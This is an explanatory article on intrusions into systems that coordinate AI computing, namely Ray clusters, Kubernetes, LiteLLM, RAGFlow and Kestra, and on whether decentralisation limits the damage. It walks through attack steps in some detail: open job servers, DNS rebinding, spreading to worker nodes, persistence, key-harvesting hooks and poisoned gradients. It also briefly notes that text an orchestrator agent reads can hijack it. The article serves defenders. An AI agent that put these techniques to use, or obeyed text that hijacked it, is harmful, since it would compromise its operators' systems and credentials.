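# Cyberattacks on the systems that coordinate AI computing, and whether decentralisation makes them more resilient

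## What coordinates AI computing, and what decentralising it means

Training a large AI model, or serving one to many users, usually takes more computing power than one machine can supply, so operators spread the work over many machines. The coordinator is the program, server or AI agent that decides which machine or agent does each task. The machines and agents that carry out the tasks are its workers. Engineers make a similar distinction between the control plane, which issues decisions and configuration, and the data plane, which does the work.

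Workers generally run whatever the coordinator sends them, which keeps large systems manageable but also makes the coordinator an attractive target. An attacker who compromises the coordinator can often command every machine it directs, rather than the single machine they would initially control by compromising a worker. Security engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything an attacker can reach or damage after compromising one component.

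Decentralisation is an old answer to this problem. It means arranging a system so that no single machine or owner can control or stop the whole of it. It is hard to say in general whether this makes AI computing more resilient, partly because people use the word for different arrangements, and partly because a coordinator holds several kinds of power at once.

### One training job, from submission to finished model

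Ray, an open-source framework for running programs across many machines, is a useful example because its developers say plainly what it does not protect. Suppose an engineer wants to use Ray to train a model on four GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, each in a separate machine. According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, every cluster has exactly one head node and any number of worker nodes. The head node can also do ordinary work, but only it runs the management processes. These include the Global Control Service (GCS), which keeps the cluster's records, and the autoscaler, which adds and removes workers.

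The engineer submits the job to a server on the head node through an ordinary web request, using either Ray's command-line tool or its Python library. According to Ray's *Python SDK Overview*, the request consists mainly of a shell command and a description of what the command needs, namely a directory of code and perhaps some packages to install. The command runs on the head node itself unless the engineer reserves processors for it. Because a job is designed to run any code, the owner must first of all trust the coordinator to let in only the right people. According to Ray's *Security* page, anybody who can reach the ports of the dashboard, the job server or the interactive client can run arbitrary code on the cluster. Intruders have taken over Ray clusters this way.

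Ray had no built-in authentication until release 2.52.0 introduced a token, a secret that each request must carry. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, still described the token as opt-in when it advised users about CVE-2025-62593, a flaw that exposed clusters to scripts on malicious web pages. Ray's developers plan to turn authentication on by default for local clusters in release 2.59 and for all clusters in 2.61. This closes the largest gap, but every node and client of a cluster holds the same token, which is stored by default in a plain text file and, as the developers point out, never expires. Because the token is shared, it can't identify who sent a request, and a copy stolen from any worker also works on the head node.

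If the job then requests more resources than the cluster has free, the autoscaler starts new worker nodes, so in a rented cloud the coordinator can add to its owner's bill. Ray's autoscaler responds to the resources a job requests, not to how busy the processors are. A job that requests fifty machines gets them even if it barely uses them, up to any limit the owner has set.

The trainer, the part of the job that manages the training run, then starts the requested number of workers and runs the same training function on each. In Ray, the engineer writes this function in ordinary Python, and it typically loads the model and the data, trains, and saves the results. At this step the owner trusts the coordinator to pass on the right code. Ray will not detect if the code has been swapped. Its developers write that it does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit,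 which is software that hides an intruder's presence. Ray also does not try to isolate jobs in one cluster from each other, so teams that need protection from each other need separate clusters.

Training itself is a loop. In each step every worker runs its copy of the model on its own share of the data and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which each of the model's weights should move to reduce the error. The workers combine their gradients and all apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical, as a Ray tutorial explains. With *n* workers, weights *w*, gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₙ and a step size *η*, the plainest version is:

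*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

The workers exchange gradients with each other, so this part of the job is already distributed across many machines, but that does not make it safe. A worker that reports *g*₁ + *d* instead of *g*₁ moves every worker's weights by an extra −*ηd*/*n*, and nothing in the formula limits *d*. If there are four workers, a dishonest one can cancel the effect of averaging by making its error four times as large. The owner therefore relies on the coordinator to choose who joins the group.

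According to Ray's *Configuring Persistent Storage*, a training job on several machines needs one shared storage location, normally a cloud bucket. The job saves the finished model there, along with checkpoints, which are snapshots from which training can resume after a machine fails. By convention a single worker saves the checkpoints, but every node in the cluster needs access to the bucket. One of the configuration examples puts the storage keys directly in the run's settings. Anyone who obtains such keys can copy the model. They can probably also replace it before it is deployed, since the job has to write to the bucket.

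When the job ends, the engineer checks with the job server whether it succeeded and fetches the logs. The status and logs also come from the head node, so an intruder who controls that node can alter the job and still report success.

### Kinds of coordinator

Ray and Kubernetes are cluster schedulers, programs that assign work to machines. Many companies use Kubernetes to run software of every kind, in units called pods. Its control plane consists of an API server that receives requests, a database called etcd that stores the state of the cluster, a scheduler that assigns each new pod to a machine, and controllers that bring the cluster into the state its users have requested. The maintainers of Kubernetes equate access to etcd with root permission, meaning unlimited rights, over the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, permission to create workloads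 in one section of a cluster implicitly grants access to the passwords and storage volumes that pods in that section can mount. A user with no explicit right to read a password can therefore start a pod that reads it. Ray can also run inside Kubernetes, with each Ray node as a pod, in which case whoever controls Kubernetes also controls Ray.

An AI gateway is a service between applications and AI models. An application sends it a prompt, and the gateway selects a model, attaches the key for that model's provider, forwards the request and returns the answer. Companies like gateways because their programmers no longer need a separate key for every provider, and the company can track spending in one place. However, the gateway usually stores all those keys, and every prompt and answer passes through it in readable form. A gateway might control no GPUs, but an attacker who compromises it could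 steal any keys it stores, read prompts and answers, and change answers before they reach the application.

Workflow engines run fixed sequences of steps, such as fetching a document, having a model summarise it, writing the summary to a database and notifying a colleague. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes workflows built on large language models (LLMs) as predefined pipelines that chain model tasks with calls to outside services, software tools or scripts. To run unattended, the engine needs standing access to each service it uses. An intruder who breaks into the engine gains that access and can add steps to the sequence.

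In federated learning, an aggregation server coordinates training on data that stays with its owners. The server sends the current model to selected participants, such as hospitals or phones. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns only the changed weights. The server then combines them, usually in an average that gives participants with more data more influence. The attraction is that the raw data never reaches the server, but participants still have to trust the server to choose fairly who takes part, count each contribution correctly and send everyone the same model. They also have to trust it with their updates, from which an attacker can sometimes reconstruct part of the data.

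The newest kind of coordinator is a language model. An agent is a model equipped by software with tools and memory so that it can act, and an orchestrator agent divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. Reid and colleagues call the orchestrator "a single point of control" and note that the delegates generally cannot see the full task. A delegate therefore has little basis for noticing that an instruction makes no sense. Unlike a scheduler, an orchestrator agent takes instructions in ordinary language, and text it reads while working can hijack it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes how, even without an attacker, one invented fact or misrouted message can spread through successive rounds until it is hard to find where the failure began.

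### Three things "decentralised" can mean

"Decentralised" can describe how many machines make a system's decisions, whether those machines need each other's agreement, or how many independent owners they have. The number of machines determines how many an attacker must knock out to stop the system. If the machines need each other's agreement, a subverted one cannot act alone. The number of owners matters because one stolen administrator password, court order or bankruptcy can affect every machine that a single owner runs.

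A Ray cluster with default settings is centralised on all three counts: one head node, no second opinion, one owner.

A replicated system runs several copies of its coordinator under one operator, so that losing a copy does not stop the service. Kubernetes is the usual example. According to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, an operator can run several API servers and balance traffic between them. Its database can also have several members, commonly three or five, and a change takes effect only when a majority of them, called a quorum, accept it. This keeps the records and the order of changes consistent across the members, but it does not check whether a request is legitimate. If an intruder with valid credentials submits a malicious change through any API server, the database members will copy it.

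Federated learning spreads ownership of the data and the machines that train on it, but control usually stays with one server. Google has trained its phone keyboard's word suggestions this way. Many people own the phones, but Google runs the server and writes the app that does the training on each phone, so the system is much less decentralised than the number of participants suggests.

In a peer-to-peer design, participants exchange work and data directly, with no central server to assign the work. In Petals, a volunteer project for running large language models, each volunteer hosts a few layers of a model, and a user's computer finds a chain of volunteers who together hold the whole model. Petals has many machines and many owners but no general vote among them, and the user's computer relies on the volunteers in its chain.

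| Design | Example | Machines that decide | Agreement needed | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Ray with default settings | One | None | One |
| Replicated | Kubernetes with several API servers and database members | Several | A majority of database members, on the records only | One |
| Federated | Phone keyboard | Usually one server | None between participants | One for the server, many for the phones |
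| Peer-to-peer | Petals | Many | None across the network | Many |

A group of AI agents can be decentralised in one of the three senses but not the others. Reid and colleagues describe a "collaborative swarm" in which agents solve a problem through discussion, with no central controller. But in the systems they describe, one organisation configures and deploys every agent, so an attacker who gets into its deployment system could change the agents directly instead of trying to influence their discussion. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs. This is a shared flaw, meaning one weakness present in many components. It can cancel the benefit of having many components even when their owners are independent, because independent owners often run the same software.

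### What an attack can damage, and what resilience consists of

Availability means a system works when its users need it. Integrity means its data, code and results are correct and free of unauthorised changes. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read what it holds. In the training job above, a failed head node is a loss of availability, a false gradient or a swapped checkpoint is a loss of integrity, and a copied model or storage key is a loss of confidentiality.

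Resilience here means the ability to resist an attack, limit its reach, keep working during it and recover afterwards. A design can improve one of these without improving another. Ray's *GCS Fault Tolerance* describes an example. By default, the GCS keeps its records in memory, and if it fails, the entire cluster fails. An operator can have it save them to Redis, a separate database, so that a restarted GCS can resume from those records. While the GCS is down, running tasks continue, but the cluster cannot start new worker processes or admit new machines, and a node that fails to reconnect within 60 seconds (the default) shuts down. Saving the records makes the cluster much better at recovering and at working through a failure. But only one GCS may be alive at any time, so control is as centralised as before, and an intruder who takes over the GCS controls just as much. The operator also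 has to secure Redis.

Decentralising control involves the same kind of trade-off on a larger scale. Every extra copy of a model protects against its loss but gives a thief one more place to steal it from. Using strangers' machines removes the single owner whose failure would stop everything, but exposes the work to operators who may return false results or read what they are given. Requiring participants to agree before the system acts makes it harder for one compromised machine to act alone, but the system cannot act if too many participants are offline. Combining these effects into a single "security" score would be a mistake, because a hospital that trains on patient records and a volunteer network that serves a public model could reasonably make opposite choices.

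Several kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this question. Intrusion reports document what attackers have done with coordinators, but only in the cases that somebody noticed and published. Internet scans count the coordinators that strangers can reach, and decoy servers record who tries to break in. Theory establishes how many dishonest participants a system can tolerate, given assumptions that a real network may not meet. Controlled experiments test defences and particular attacks, including poisoned updates in shared training, false results from untrusted computers, and agents that mislead other agents. Decentralised AI networks already in operation have to cope with strangers, often with money at stake. Cloud outages and peer-to-peer botnets (networks of hijacked computers that take orders without a central server) mostly have little to do with AI, but they are the nearest thing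 to a natural experiment. The outages show what happens when many services depend on one operator, and the botnets have had to survive determined attempts to shut them down.

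## Reported intrusions into cluster schedulers

Attackers used Ray's job server to take over AI clusters in at least two campaigns, one in 2023–24 and another in 2025. They got in because the server accepted commands from anyone who could connect to it. Kubernetes checks who is sending commands, but in 2025 intruders took over a cryptocurrency exchange's cluster with one stolen credential.

### Why an open job server is enough

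Remote code execution means running your own commands on someone else's machine over a network. Attackers normally need a programming error to do this, such as a web form that mishandles input. They don't need one with Ray, because its job server is designed to run commands and, before release 2.52.0, could not check who had sent them.

The security firm Bishop Fox reported the problem in 2023. According to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, an attacker needed only access to the right ports and basic Python knowledge. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2023-48022, and OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2023-48022*, 2023).

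Ray's maintainers dispute that CVE-2023-48022 is a flaw. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale announced that it had fixed the other four of five problems that researchers had recently published, and it called all five bugs rather than vulnerabilities. OSV records the company's position that the report of CVE-2023-48022 is irrelevant because Ray is "not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". VentureBeat reported that the company also called the behaviour "an expected behavior and a product feature".

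This argument has some merit, since plenty of internal software relies on a firewall to keep strangers out, and Ray can't be expected to distinguish malicious jobs from legitimate ones. But that doesn't justify accepting jobs from anyone, and Anyscale itself pointed out in 2024 that the Ray clusters it hosts for customers have authentication enabled.

The dispute also meant that administrators could not remove the flaw by upgrading, as they usually would, because no version of Ray lacked it. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, argue that this left organisations running exploitable software without knowing it, even when they kept Ray up to date. Both researchers work for Oligo Security, which discovered both campaigns described below and sells software for detecting attacks on running programs.

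### The 2023–24 campaign

Attackers were using the open job server before its flaw had a catalogue number. OSV dates the flaw's publication to 28 November 2023, but MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used reference on attackers' methods, dates the first activity to September of that year. The victims included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. The attackers had controlled some of the machines for at least seven months when Oligo Security made the campaign public in March 2024.

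The attackers ran cryptominers, programs that earn digital currency by doing large amounts of calculation, while the victims paid for the hardware and electricity. They also stole passwords and data from running AI jobs. Many of the machines still held a history of the commands their users had typed, which can show an intruder what the machine does and sometimes contains production passwords.

It is hard to say how many clusters the attackers took over. Oligo wrote in 2024 that hundreds of companies had been exposed. Lumelsky and Elbaz later put the number of servers in the thousands, but described them as compromised in one passage and exposed in another. An exposed server is one that an outsider could enter, whether or not anyone has.

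Anyscale responded that the affected clusters were misconfigured, and released a tool that let operators check whether outsiders could reach their ports. The tool helped operators who ran it, but the job server still accepted anonymous commands by default.

### ShadowRay 2.0, stage by stage

In early November 2025 Oligo's researchers found a different group of attackers, which called itself IronErn440, using the same open interface. Lumelsky and Elbaz published their account on 18 November and suggested that the operation might go back to September 2024.

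The attackers first searched for clusters by sending a small job to large numbers of internet addresses. The job only made the receiving machine contact a public logging service. Each contact showed that a machine would run a stranger's commands, so the attackers could read their list of targets from the log. Lumelsky and Elbaz think this method also helped the attackers avoid the usual defences against scanning.

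They then submitted jobs that examined the machine, followed by longer scripts. Some scripts initially looked for machines with at least four processors, a minimum the attackers later raised to eight. When a script failed, for instance because it lacked a permission, Ray wrote the error into the job's log. The dashboard was as open as the job server, so the attackers could read the log, correct the script and try again. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude from the tidy comments and pointless status messages that a language model wrote the scripts. This is plausible, but a script's style is weak evidence of who or what wrote it.

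The attackers spread from the head node to the workers using Ray's placement feature, which lets a programmer pin a task to a particular machine, such as the only one that holds the right data. They had Ray list every live node in the cluster, then submitted one malicious task pinned to each. This required no second flaw and no further passwords. A firewall between the workers would not have helped, because the scheduler has to be able to reach all of them to assign tasks.

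Another script counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested 60 per cent of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the attacker was trying to avoid notice by leaving the owner enough capacity to keep working. In one cluster of more than a thousand machines, they found 60 per cent of the cluster running at full capacity, so the script did not necessarily keep each machine below 60 per cent. They put the yearly rental price of hardware on this scale at more than $3 million in one place and $4 million in another.

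The attackers also set up ways to keep their access. On each machine, they scheduled a task that downloaded and ran their latest script every 15 minutes. They disguised other programs as system services and added their own login key so that they could return without going through Ray. They opened reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's machine to the attacker's that let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. One of these stayed open for 22 hours. By this stage the attackers no longer needed the coordinator, so an owner who closed Ray's ports or replaced the head node would still have had to clean every worker.

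On one cluster with Nvidia A100 GPUs, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity even though about 24 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute this to a miner that Ray wasn't tracking. A model sitting idle in memory can produce the same reading, so the dashboard alone doesn't prove their explanation, but the attackers did later switch to a mining program made for GPUs. Either way, an owner who monitors a cluster only through its coordinator is relying on the component that the attackers control.

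Several criminal groups had found the same clusters and fought over them. IronErn440's scripts killed rival miners and blocked their network connections. The scripts also killed other processes that used more than a quarter of a processor, a rule that also catches ordinary AI work. The researchers found that the attackers often terminated legitimate jobs, so the victims lost some availability as well as computing time.

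The credentials were probably worth more to many owners than the processors. Jobs often receive passwords through environment variables, which are settings a program inherits when it starts, and anyone who controls the machine can read them. In one case the attackers took credentials that gave full administrative rights over a production database. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found cloud keys on compromised machines, and one server had access to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets.

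Lumelsky and Elbaz say that the attackers could have copied the models, but do not claim that they did. Wiz, another security vendor, lists proprietary models and datasets among what was stolen in its summary of the campaign, but offers no evidence beyond Oligo's. Lumelsky and Elbaz also do not report that anyone altered a model or a training run, though the attackers' access would have allowed it, and such a change would have been harder to notice than a cryptominer.

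Finally, the attackers used captured clusters to look for more. A compromised cluster sent the small test job to other Ray servers around the world, and those that responded received the full set of scripts and began searching in turn. Some clusters also held a tool for flooding websites with connections, which the attackers aimed at a port that mining pools commonly use. (A mining pool is a service that combines the work of many miners.)

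Having many independent owners did not protect the clusters from this onward spread. The victims were separate organisations with separate administrators, and no single owner's password would have opened all their clusters. The attackers reached them anyway because every victim had deployed the same software with the same open interface.

### The attackers' central repository

IronErn440's botnet had a central point of its own. The infected machines downloaded their scripts from one repository on GitLab, a public service where programmers store and share code. The attackers could edit a script once, and every machine that checked for updates would be running the new version within about 15 minutes.

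Defenders could also have the repository taken down. Oligo reported it, and GitLab deleted it along with the attackers' account on 5 November 2025. By 10 November the group had a new account on GitHub. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours.

The botnet was therefore easy to disrupt but recovered quickly. The attackers could easily replace the repository, since it held only copies of scripts that they could upload elsewhere. They had other servers for their reverse shells and for some downloads. Most importantly, the victims' job servers remained open, so the attackers could submit a job pointing to the new location to any cluster that had lost contact. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the second phase was more successful than the first, and that the group rose to first place among the hundred or so miners in its new mining pool. They don't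 establish how many machines the attackers regained in this way and how many were new victims.

To end the campaign, a defender would have had to close the open clusters, which belonged to many different people. Past takedown attempts show that botnets without a central server are even harder to stop.

### How a web page could reach a private cluster

Anyscale's argument that Ray belongs on a controlled network rests on the assumption that such a network keeps out strangers' commands. CVE-2025-62593 undermined that assumption, because a developer's web browser sits inside the network and runs code written by strangers.

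Suppose a developer runs Ray on a laptop and has set it to accept connections only from the laptop itself. Nobody on the internet can connect to it, but the laptop's browser can, and two barriers were meant to stop web pages from exploiting this. The first was built into Ray. Browsers identify themselves in a line of text sent with each request, and this line normally begins with "Mozilla", so Ray's job server rejected any request whose line began that way. But the technical standard for web requests allows a page's script to change the line. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that Firefox and Safari follow the standard, while Chrome does not and so was not a practical way in.

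The other barrier is the same-origin policy, a rule in every browser that restricts what a page's script can do with other sites. The attackers get around it with DNS rebinding. DNS is the internet's directory, which translates a site's name into a numerical address. The developer visits a malicious page, which loads from the attackers' server under a name they control. The attackers then change the directory entry so that the same name leads to the developer's laptop. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the laptop as part of the same site, and the page's script can now submit a job to Ray.

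A malicious advertisement on a legitimate page can trigger the attack without the developer clicking on anything. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*, attackers can use the same method against Ray on other machines in the network. A cluster behind an office firewall is therefore at risk if one person in the office opens a page that carries the attack.

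Ray's developers fixed this in release 2.52.0, on 26 November 2025, by replacing the check for "Mozilla" with proper controls on which sites a browser request may come from. Two days later, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted only a proof of concept (a working demonstration) in the flaw's official record, MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025). On 17 August 2026 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. The listing confirms that real attacks took place, but does not show how many clusters they affected.

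In February 2026, a web page open in a browser could still delete jobs or shut down services on a Ray cluster if the cluster's dashboard was reachable and its owner had not turned on authentication, according to Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2026). Ray 2.54.0 fixed this flaw.

### Whether authentication is now the default

If Ray had required a token, the server would have rejected the ShadowRay attackers' first test job. Requiring a token also defeats the browser attack because, as Saglam notes, a script from another site cannot read or guess the token. It therefore matters a good deal whether Ray's users have to turn on token authentication themselves.

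*Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) said that the feature would ship as "an opt-out", which suggests that it would be on unless a user disabled it. But release 2.52.0 shipped with it off. The public catalogue of software flaws lists that default as a flaw in its own right, CVE-2025-34351. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351 Detail*, its page in the US government's vulnerability database, warns that anyone with network access can still run code on a cluster with authentication off. In May 2026, Ray's *Token Authentication* still gave "disabled" as the default mode.

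The default has since begun to change. From release 2.59, a program that starts its own local cluster gets a token automatically. An operator who starts a head node by hand gets authentication only if a token already exists on the machine. Otherwise, according to Ray's developers, the cluster starts open and logs a warning. For release 2.61, they plan to prevent the head node from starting without a token unless the operator switches authentication off on every node and client.

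None of this protects clusters whose owners do not upgrade, and many of the people who left a dashboard open to the internet for years may be slow to do so. Eavesdroppers may also be able to copy the token if an operator exposes a cluster without encrypting the connection. Even with authentication, a cluster's security still depends on whoever holds the credentials, as the Kubernetes intrusion showed.

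### One token that opened a Kubernetes cluster

In mid-2025, intruders stole millions in cryptocurrency from an exchange that has not been publicly named. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated the theft and linked it to Slow Pisces, a North Korean state-sponsored group also known as Lazarus. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (Van Klinken, 2026) recounts Unit 42's findings.

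The attackers sent a developer a targeted phishing message and gained control of the developer's workstation, where a privileged session with the company's cloud was already open. They used this session to start their own pod in the production cluster.

The attackers wanted the credential stored in the pod. Programs in a Kubernetes cluster sometimes need to send instructions to the API server, so Kubernetes can place a service account token, which works like a password, in a pod's file system. What a thief can do with the token depends on the account's rights. This token belonged to the exchange's deployment system, which automatically tests new code and puts it into service. Such a system has to make changes across the cluster, and the company had given it broad administrative rights.

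The token gave the attackers direct access to the API server. They read stored secrets, gained the ability to alter workloads in several sections of the cluster, and planted a backdoor in a production pod. From there they moved through the network to the systems that handled the money.

Van Klinken's account does not suggest that the exchange used the cluster for AI. The case matters here because many companies run AI workloads on Kubernetes, often with Ray inside it, and the same route would work equally well there. The attackers gained roughly the same control as IronErn440, since the coordinator carried out their commands. But the exchange's coordinator did require authentication, which worked as intended. The token was valid, and the API server could not detect that a thief was using it. Extra API servers would not have helped, since each would have accepted the same token.

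Unit 42 recommends giving each account only the permissions it needs and making each token expire with its pod, so that a stolen one soon stops working. If the exchange had split its deployment system into several accounts, each confined to one section of the cluster, this token would have given access to only one section. Splitting accounts this way is a modest kind of decentralisation, because it divides authority within a single company without adding machines or owners. Separate accounts would have been more work to maintain, which is presumably why one powerful account is so common.

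### How much weight the reports can bear

Intrusion reports provide their best evidence on how an attack worked. Ray's developers document that the job server runs any command it receives, and the placement feature that spread the malware is a normal part of Ray, so readers can check the central steps without trusting Oligo. The reports are also good evidence of how far an attacker can get. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw malicious jobs running across an entire cluster, and Unit 42 traced one token from a single pod to a company's finances.

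These reports are poor evidence of how often intrusions happen. Oligo could study the clusters it reported on because their dashboards were open to anyone, whereas a company that discovers an intruder on a private cluster has little reason to publish it. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say how many clusters IronErn440 took over. They put the number of exposed Ray servers above 200,000, but some of those are decoys, and an accurate count would require internet scans. Unit 42 found signs of possible token theft in 22 per cent of cloud environments in 2025, but suspicious activity is a much broader category than confirmed theft.

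The companies reporting these intrusions also have a commercial interest in them. The ShadowRay 2.0 report ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Oligo's product, which Oligo says can detect and prevent this kind of attack, and Palo Alto Networks also sells security software. This is a reason to discount words like "global" and "sophisticated", though not to think that either company invented anything. Much of the apparent corroboration also leads back to the same source. MITRE's entry on the first campaign cites security researchers' findings, and Wiz's summary of the second appears to add no observations of its own. CISA's listing comes from outside the industry, but it concerns the browser flaw, not the open job server that both ShadowRay campaigns used.

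Nobody ran a differently designed system alongside the ones that were attacked, so we can only guess from how the attacks worked how one would have fared. If an owner had split one large Ray cluster into four small ones, attackers could not have used the placement feature to reach every machine at once, as long as the clusters did not share a token or leave the same port open. Adding a second head node with the same open job server would only have given IronErn440 another way in.

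## Reported intrusions into AI gateways and workflow engines

Someone who breaks into a Ray cluster gains the use of its processors and may also find passwords that its jobs were using. AI gateways and workflow engines can run on ordinary servers with little computing power worth stealing, but they can't do their work without credentials for many other systems. In August 2026 Microsoft described three intrusions into such services. The attackers sought credentials in all three and also mined cryptocurrency in two.

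### What one break-in yields

LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, stores keys to model providers' services. Providers usually charge by use, so anyone who steals a key can run up its owner's bill. The gateway also holds the password to its own database and a master key that controls its settings, and it can run small programs that give models access to outside tools. Any code an attacker runs inside the gateway's process has the same access as the gateway.

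Suppose a company has 20 applications, and each needs its own key for a model provider. If each application stores its key, an intruder who breaks into one application gets one key, but if a gateway stores them all, an intruder who breaks into the gateway gets all 20.

On average, the gateway loses fewer keys than 20 applications with separate keys if it is harder to break into than a typical application. Let *p* be the chance that somebody breaks into a given application in a year, and *q* the same chance for the gateway. The expected number of stolen keys per year is 20 × *p* with separate keys, because each of the 20 applications could lose one, and 20 × *q* with the gateway, because a single break-in could expose all 20.

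The losses are distributed differently, though. If *p* and *q* are both 2 per cent (an invented figure) and break-ins are independent, the company with separate keys has a 33 per cent chance of losing at least one key in a year (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33) and almost no chance of losing all 20. The company with the gateway has a 2 per cent chance of losing all its provider keys and otherwise loses none.

| | 20 applications with one key each | One gateway with 20 keys |
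|---|---|---|
| Provider keys exposed by one break-in | 1 | 20 |
| Places to guard | 20 applications | The gateway and its database, plus each application's pass to the gateway |
| Routine key replacement | 20 changes in 20 places | 20 changes in one place |
| Replacement after one break-in | 1 key | 20 provider keys, the gateway's own passwords and every pass it has issued |

A gateway can therefore be a sensible choice for a company that secures it better than its other software. In all three of Microsoft's cases, anyone on the internet could reach the service.

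### A LiteLLM gateway

Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers probably got in by exploiting the gateway's exposed interface. The likely route combines two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 lets a logged-in user run commands on the gateway's machine by misusing a LiteLLM function for testing a tool before connecting it. CVE-2026-48710 is in Starlette, a web toolkit that LiteLLM uses, and can let a request past the login check in some configurations. Together, the flaws could let a stranger run commands without a password. Microsoft says its evidence is consistent with this route but does not claim to have seen the attackers use it.

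LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer had been more confident about the login check that spring, writing in *Security Townhall Updates* that, based on their investigation so far, nobody could attack the gateway without authenticating (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

The attackers first read the gateway's environment variables, which contained provider keys, the master key and the password to the gateway's database. Their script sent these out by three methods in turn, in case one failed. The attackers then installed a program disguised as a system service, checked the machine for rival cryptominers, removed some of them and tuned the processor for mining.

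Next they used the stolen password to log in to the database, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They did not need to exploit another flaw to do this, because the gateway itself had to be able to log in there. They copied records of the models the gateway could use and of the virtual keys it had issued, which applications present to the gateway in place of a provider's key. They also added their own login key to the machine and marked some of their files as unchangeable to make cleanup harder.

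Microsoft does not identify the gateway's owner or the attackers, or say how many keys the attackers took or whether they used them. It reports no tampering with prompts or answers, although the attackers controlled the program that both passed through.

### A RAGFlow server

RAGFlow is an open-source program that finds relevant passages in a company's documents and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer questions. Its users enter their model providers' keys on a settings page. The attackers modified the program to send them a copy of every key users entered from then on.

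The attackers first got the server to fetch a web address they had chosen, which showed them that they could make it contact outside machines. Several days later they were running their own code on it. Microsoft again has high confidence that they probably came in through the exposed interface, but low confidence about which known flaw, if any, let them run code. It lists four published flaws as candidates. All four affect code inside the same server process, so the monitoring software could not distinguish between them.

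The attackers attached code to the function that saves a new key. The code recorded the key, the provider and the model name, and it ignored its own errors so that the settings page would keep working if the theft failed. The attackers also changed RAGFlow's startup files so that the code would reload after a restart.

Replacing the keys, the usual response to a leak, does not stop this kind of theft. If the owner had entered new keys through the same settings page, the attackers would have received those too. The owner had to restore a clean copy of the program before changing any keys.

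Microsoft found no cryptominer on this server, although its summary of the three cases lists making money from stolen computing as a shared aim. Microsoft doesn't report how many keys the attackers captured. The attackers also left a login key inside the container (a package that runs a program separately from others on the same machine). Whether that key gave them lasting access depends on how the owner had set up the container.

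### A Kestra workflow engine

Kestra is an open-source workflow engine. Microsoft says with high confidence that the attackers probably used CVE-2026-49869, a critical flaw that lets someone skip the login. Microsoft is more cautious in its summary table, where it lists the flaw only as relevant context for an attack on the exposed service.

After getting past the login, the attackers could submit a workflow containing their own commands, and a Kestra worker ran them. Kestra, like Ray's job server, is designed to run submitted code.

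The Kestra attackers also obtained secrets belonging to programs outside Kestra. The machine ran its containers with Docker, which takes instructions through a channel called a socket. The owner had made this socket available inside Kestra's environment, as owners often do so that workflow engines can start containers for their tasks. The attackers used the socket to request the settings of the other running containers, without having to break into them. Those settings included credentials for cloud, database and other services.

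The attackers then downloaded a cryptominer, renamed it and ran it in the background. Later, a workflow fetched a script that collected more data and saved it in Kestra's key-value store, a feature for keeping small pieces of data. This left fewer files for investigators to find. Microsoft doesn't say how many containers the attackers read secrets from or whether they used any of those secrets.

Like the reports on Ray, these three cases can't show how common such intrusions are, because the sample leaves out owners without Microsoft's monitoring software. Wiz also saw attacks on LiteLLM through decoy servers it ran, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. In Microsoft's evidence, one internet address was a source of scanning against several kinds of AI service, which suggests that some of the activity was connected, though Microsoft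 does not name a group.

### The compromised LiteLLM package

Taking the three services off the public internet would probably have kept these attackers out. It would not have protected LiteLLM's users in March 2026, because their own machines downloaded the malicious code.

On 24 March attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index where Python programmers get most shared software. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM said it believed the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner used by its build system, which automatically tests and publishes new code. LiteLLM had not specified which version of Trivy to use, and the build system ran one that attackers had already tampered with.

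Two other weaknesses, according to Dholakia and Jaff, were that all the build steps shared one environment and that the credentials for publishing new versions were stored there permanently. A tool that only needed to scan code could therefore read those credentials. The attackers appear to have used them to upload their packages directly to PyPI, without going through the build system or changing LiteLLM's public source code.

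Both packages contained code that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and Kubernetes tokens. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7 the malicious code was in the gateway's server program. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reports that version 1.82.8 also had a file that ran every time Python started. On a machine with that version, starting even an unrelated Python program triggered the theft. FutureSearch, which says it first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware spread to Kubernetes clusters.

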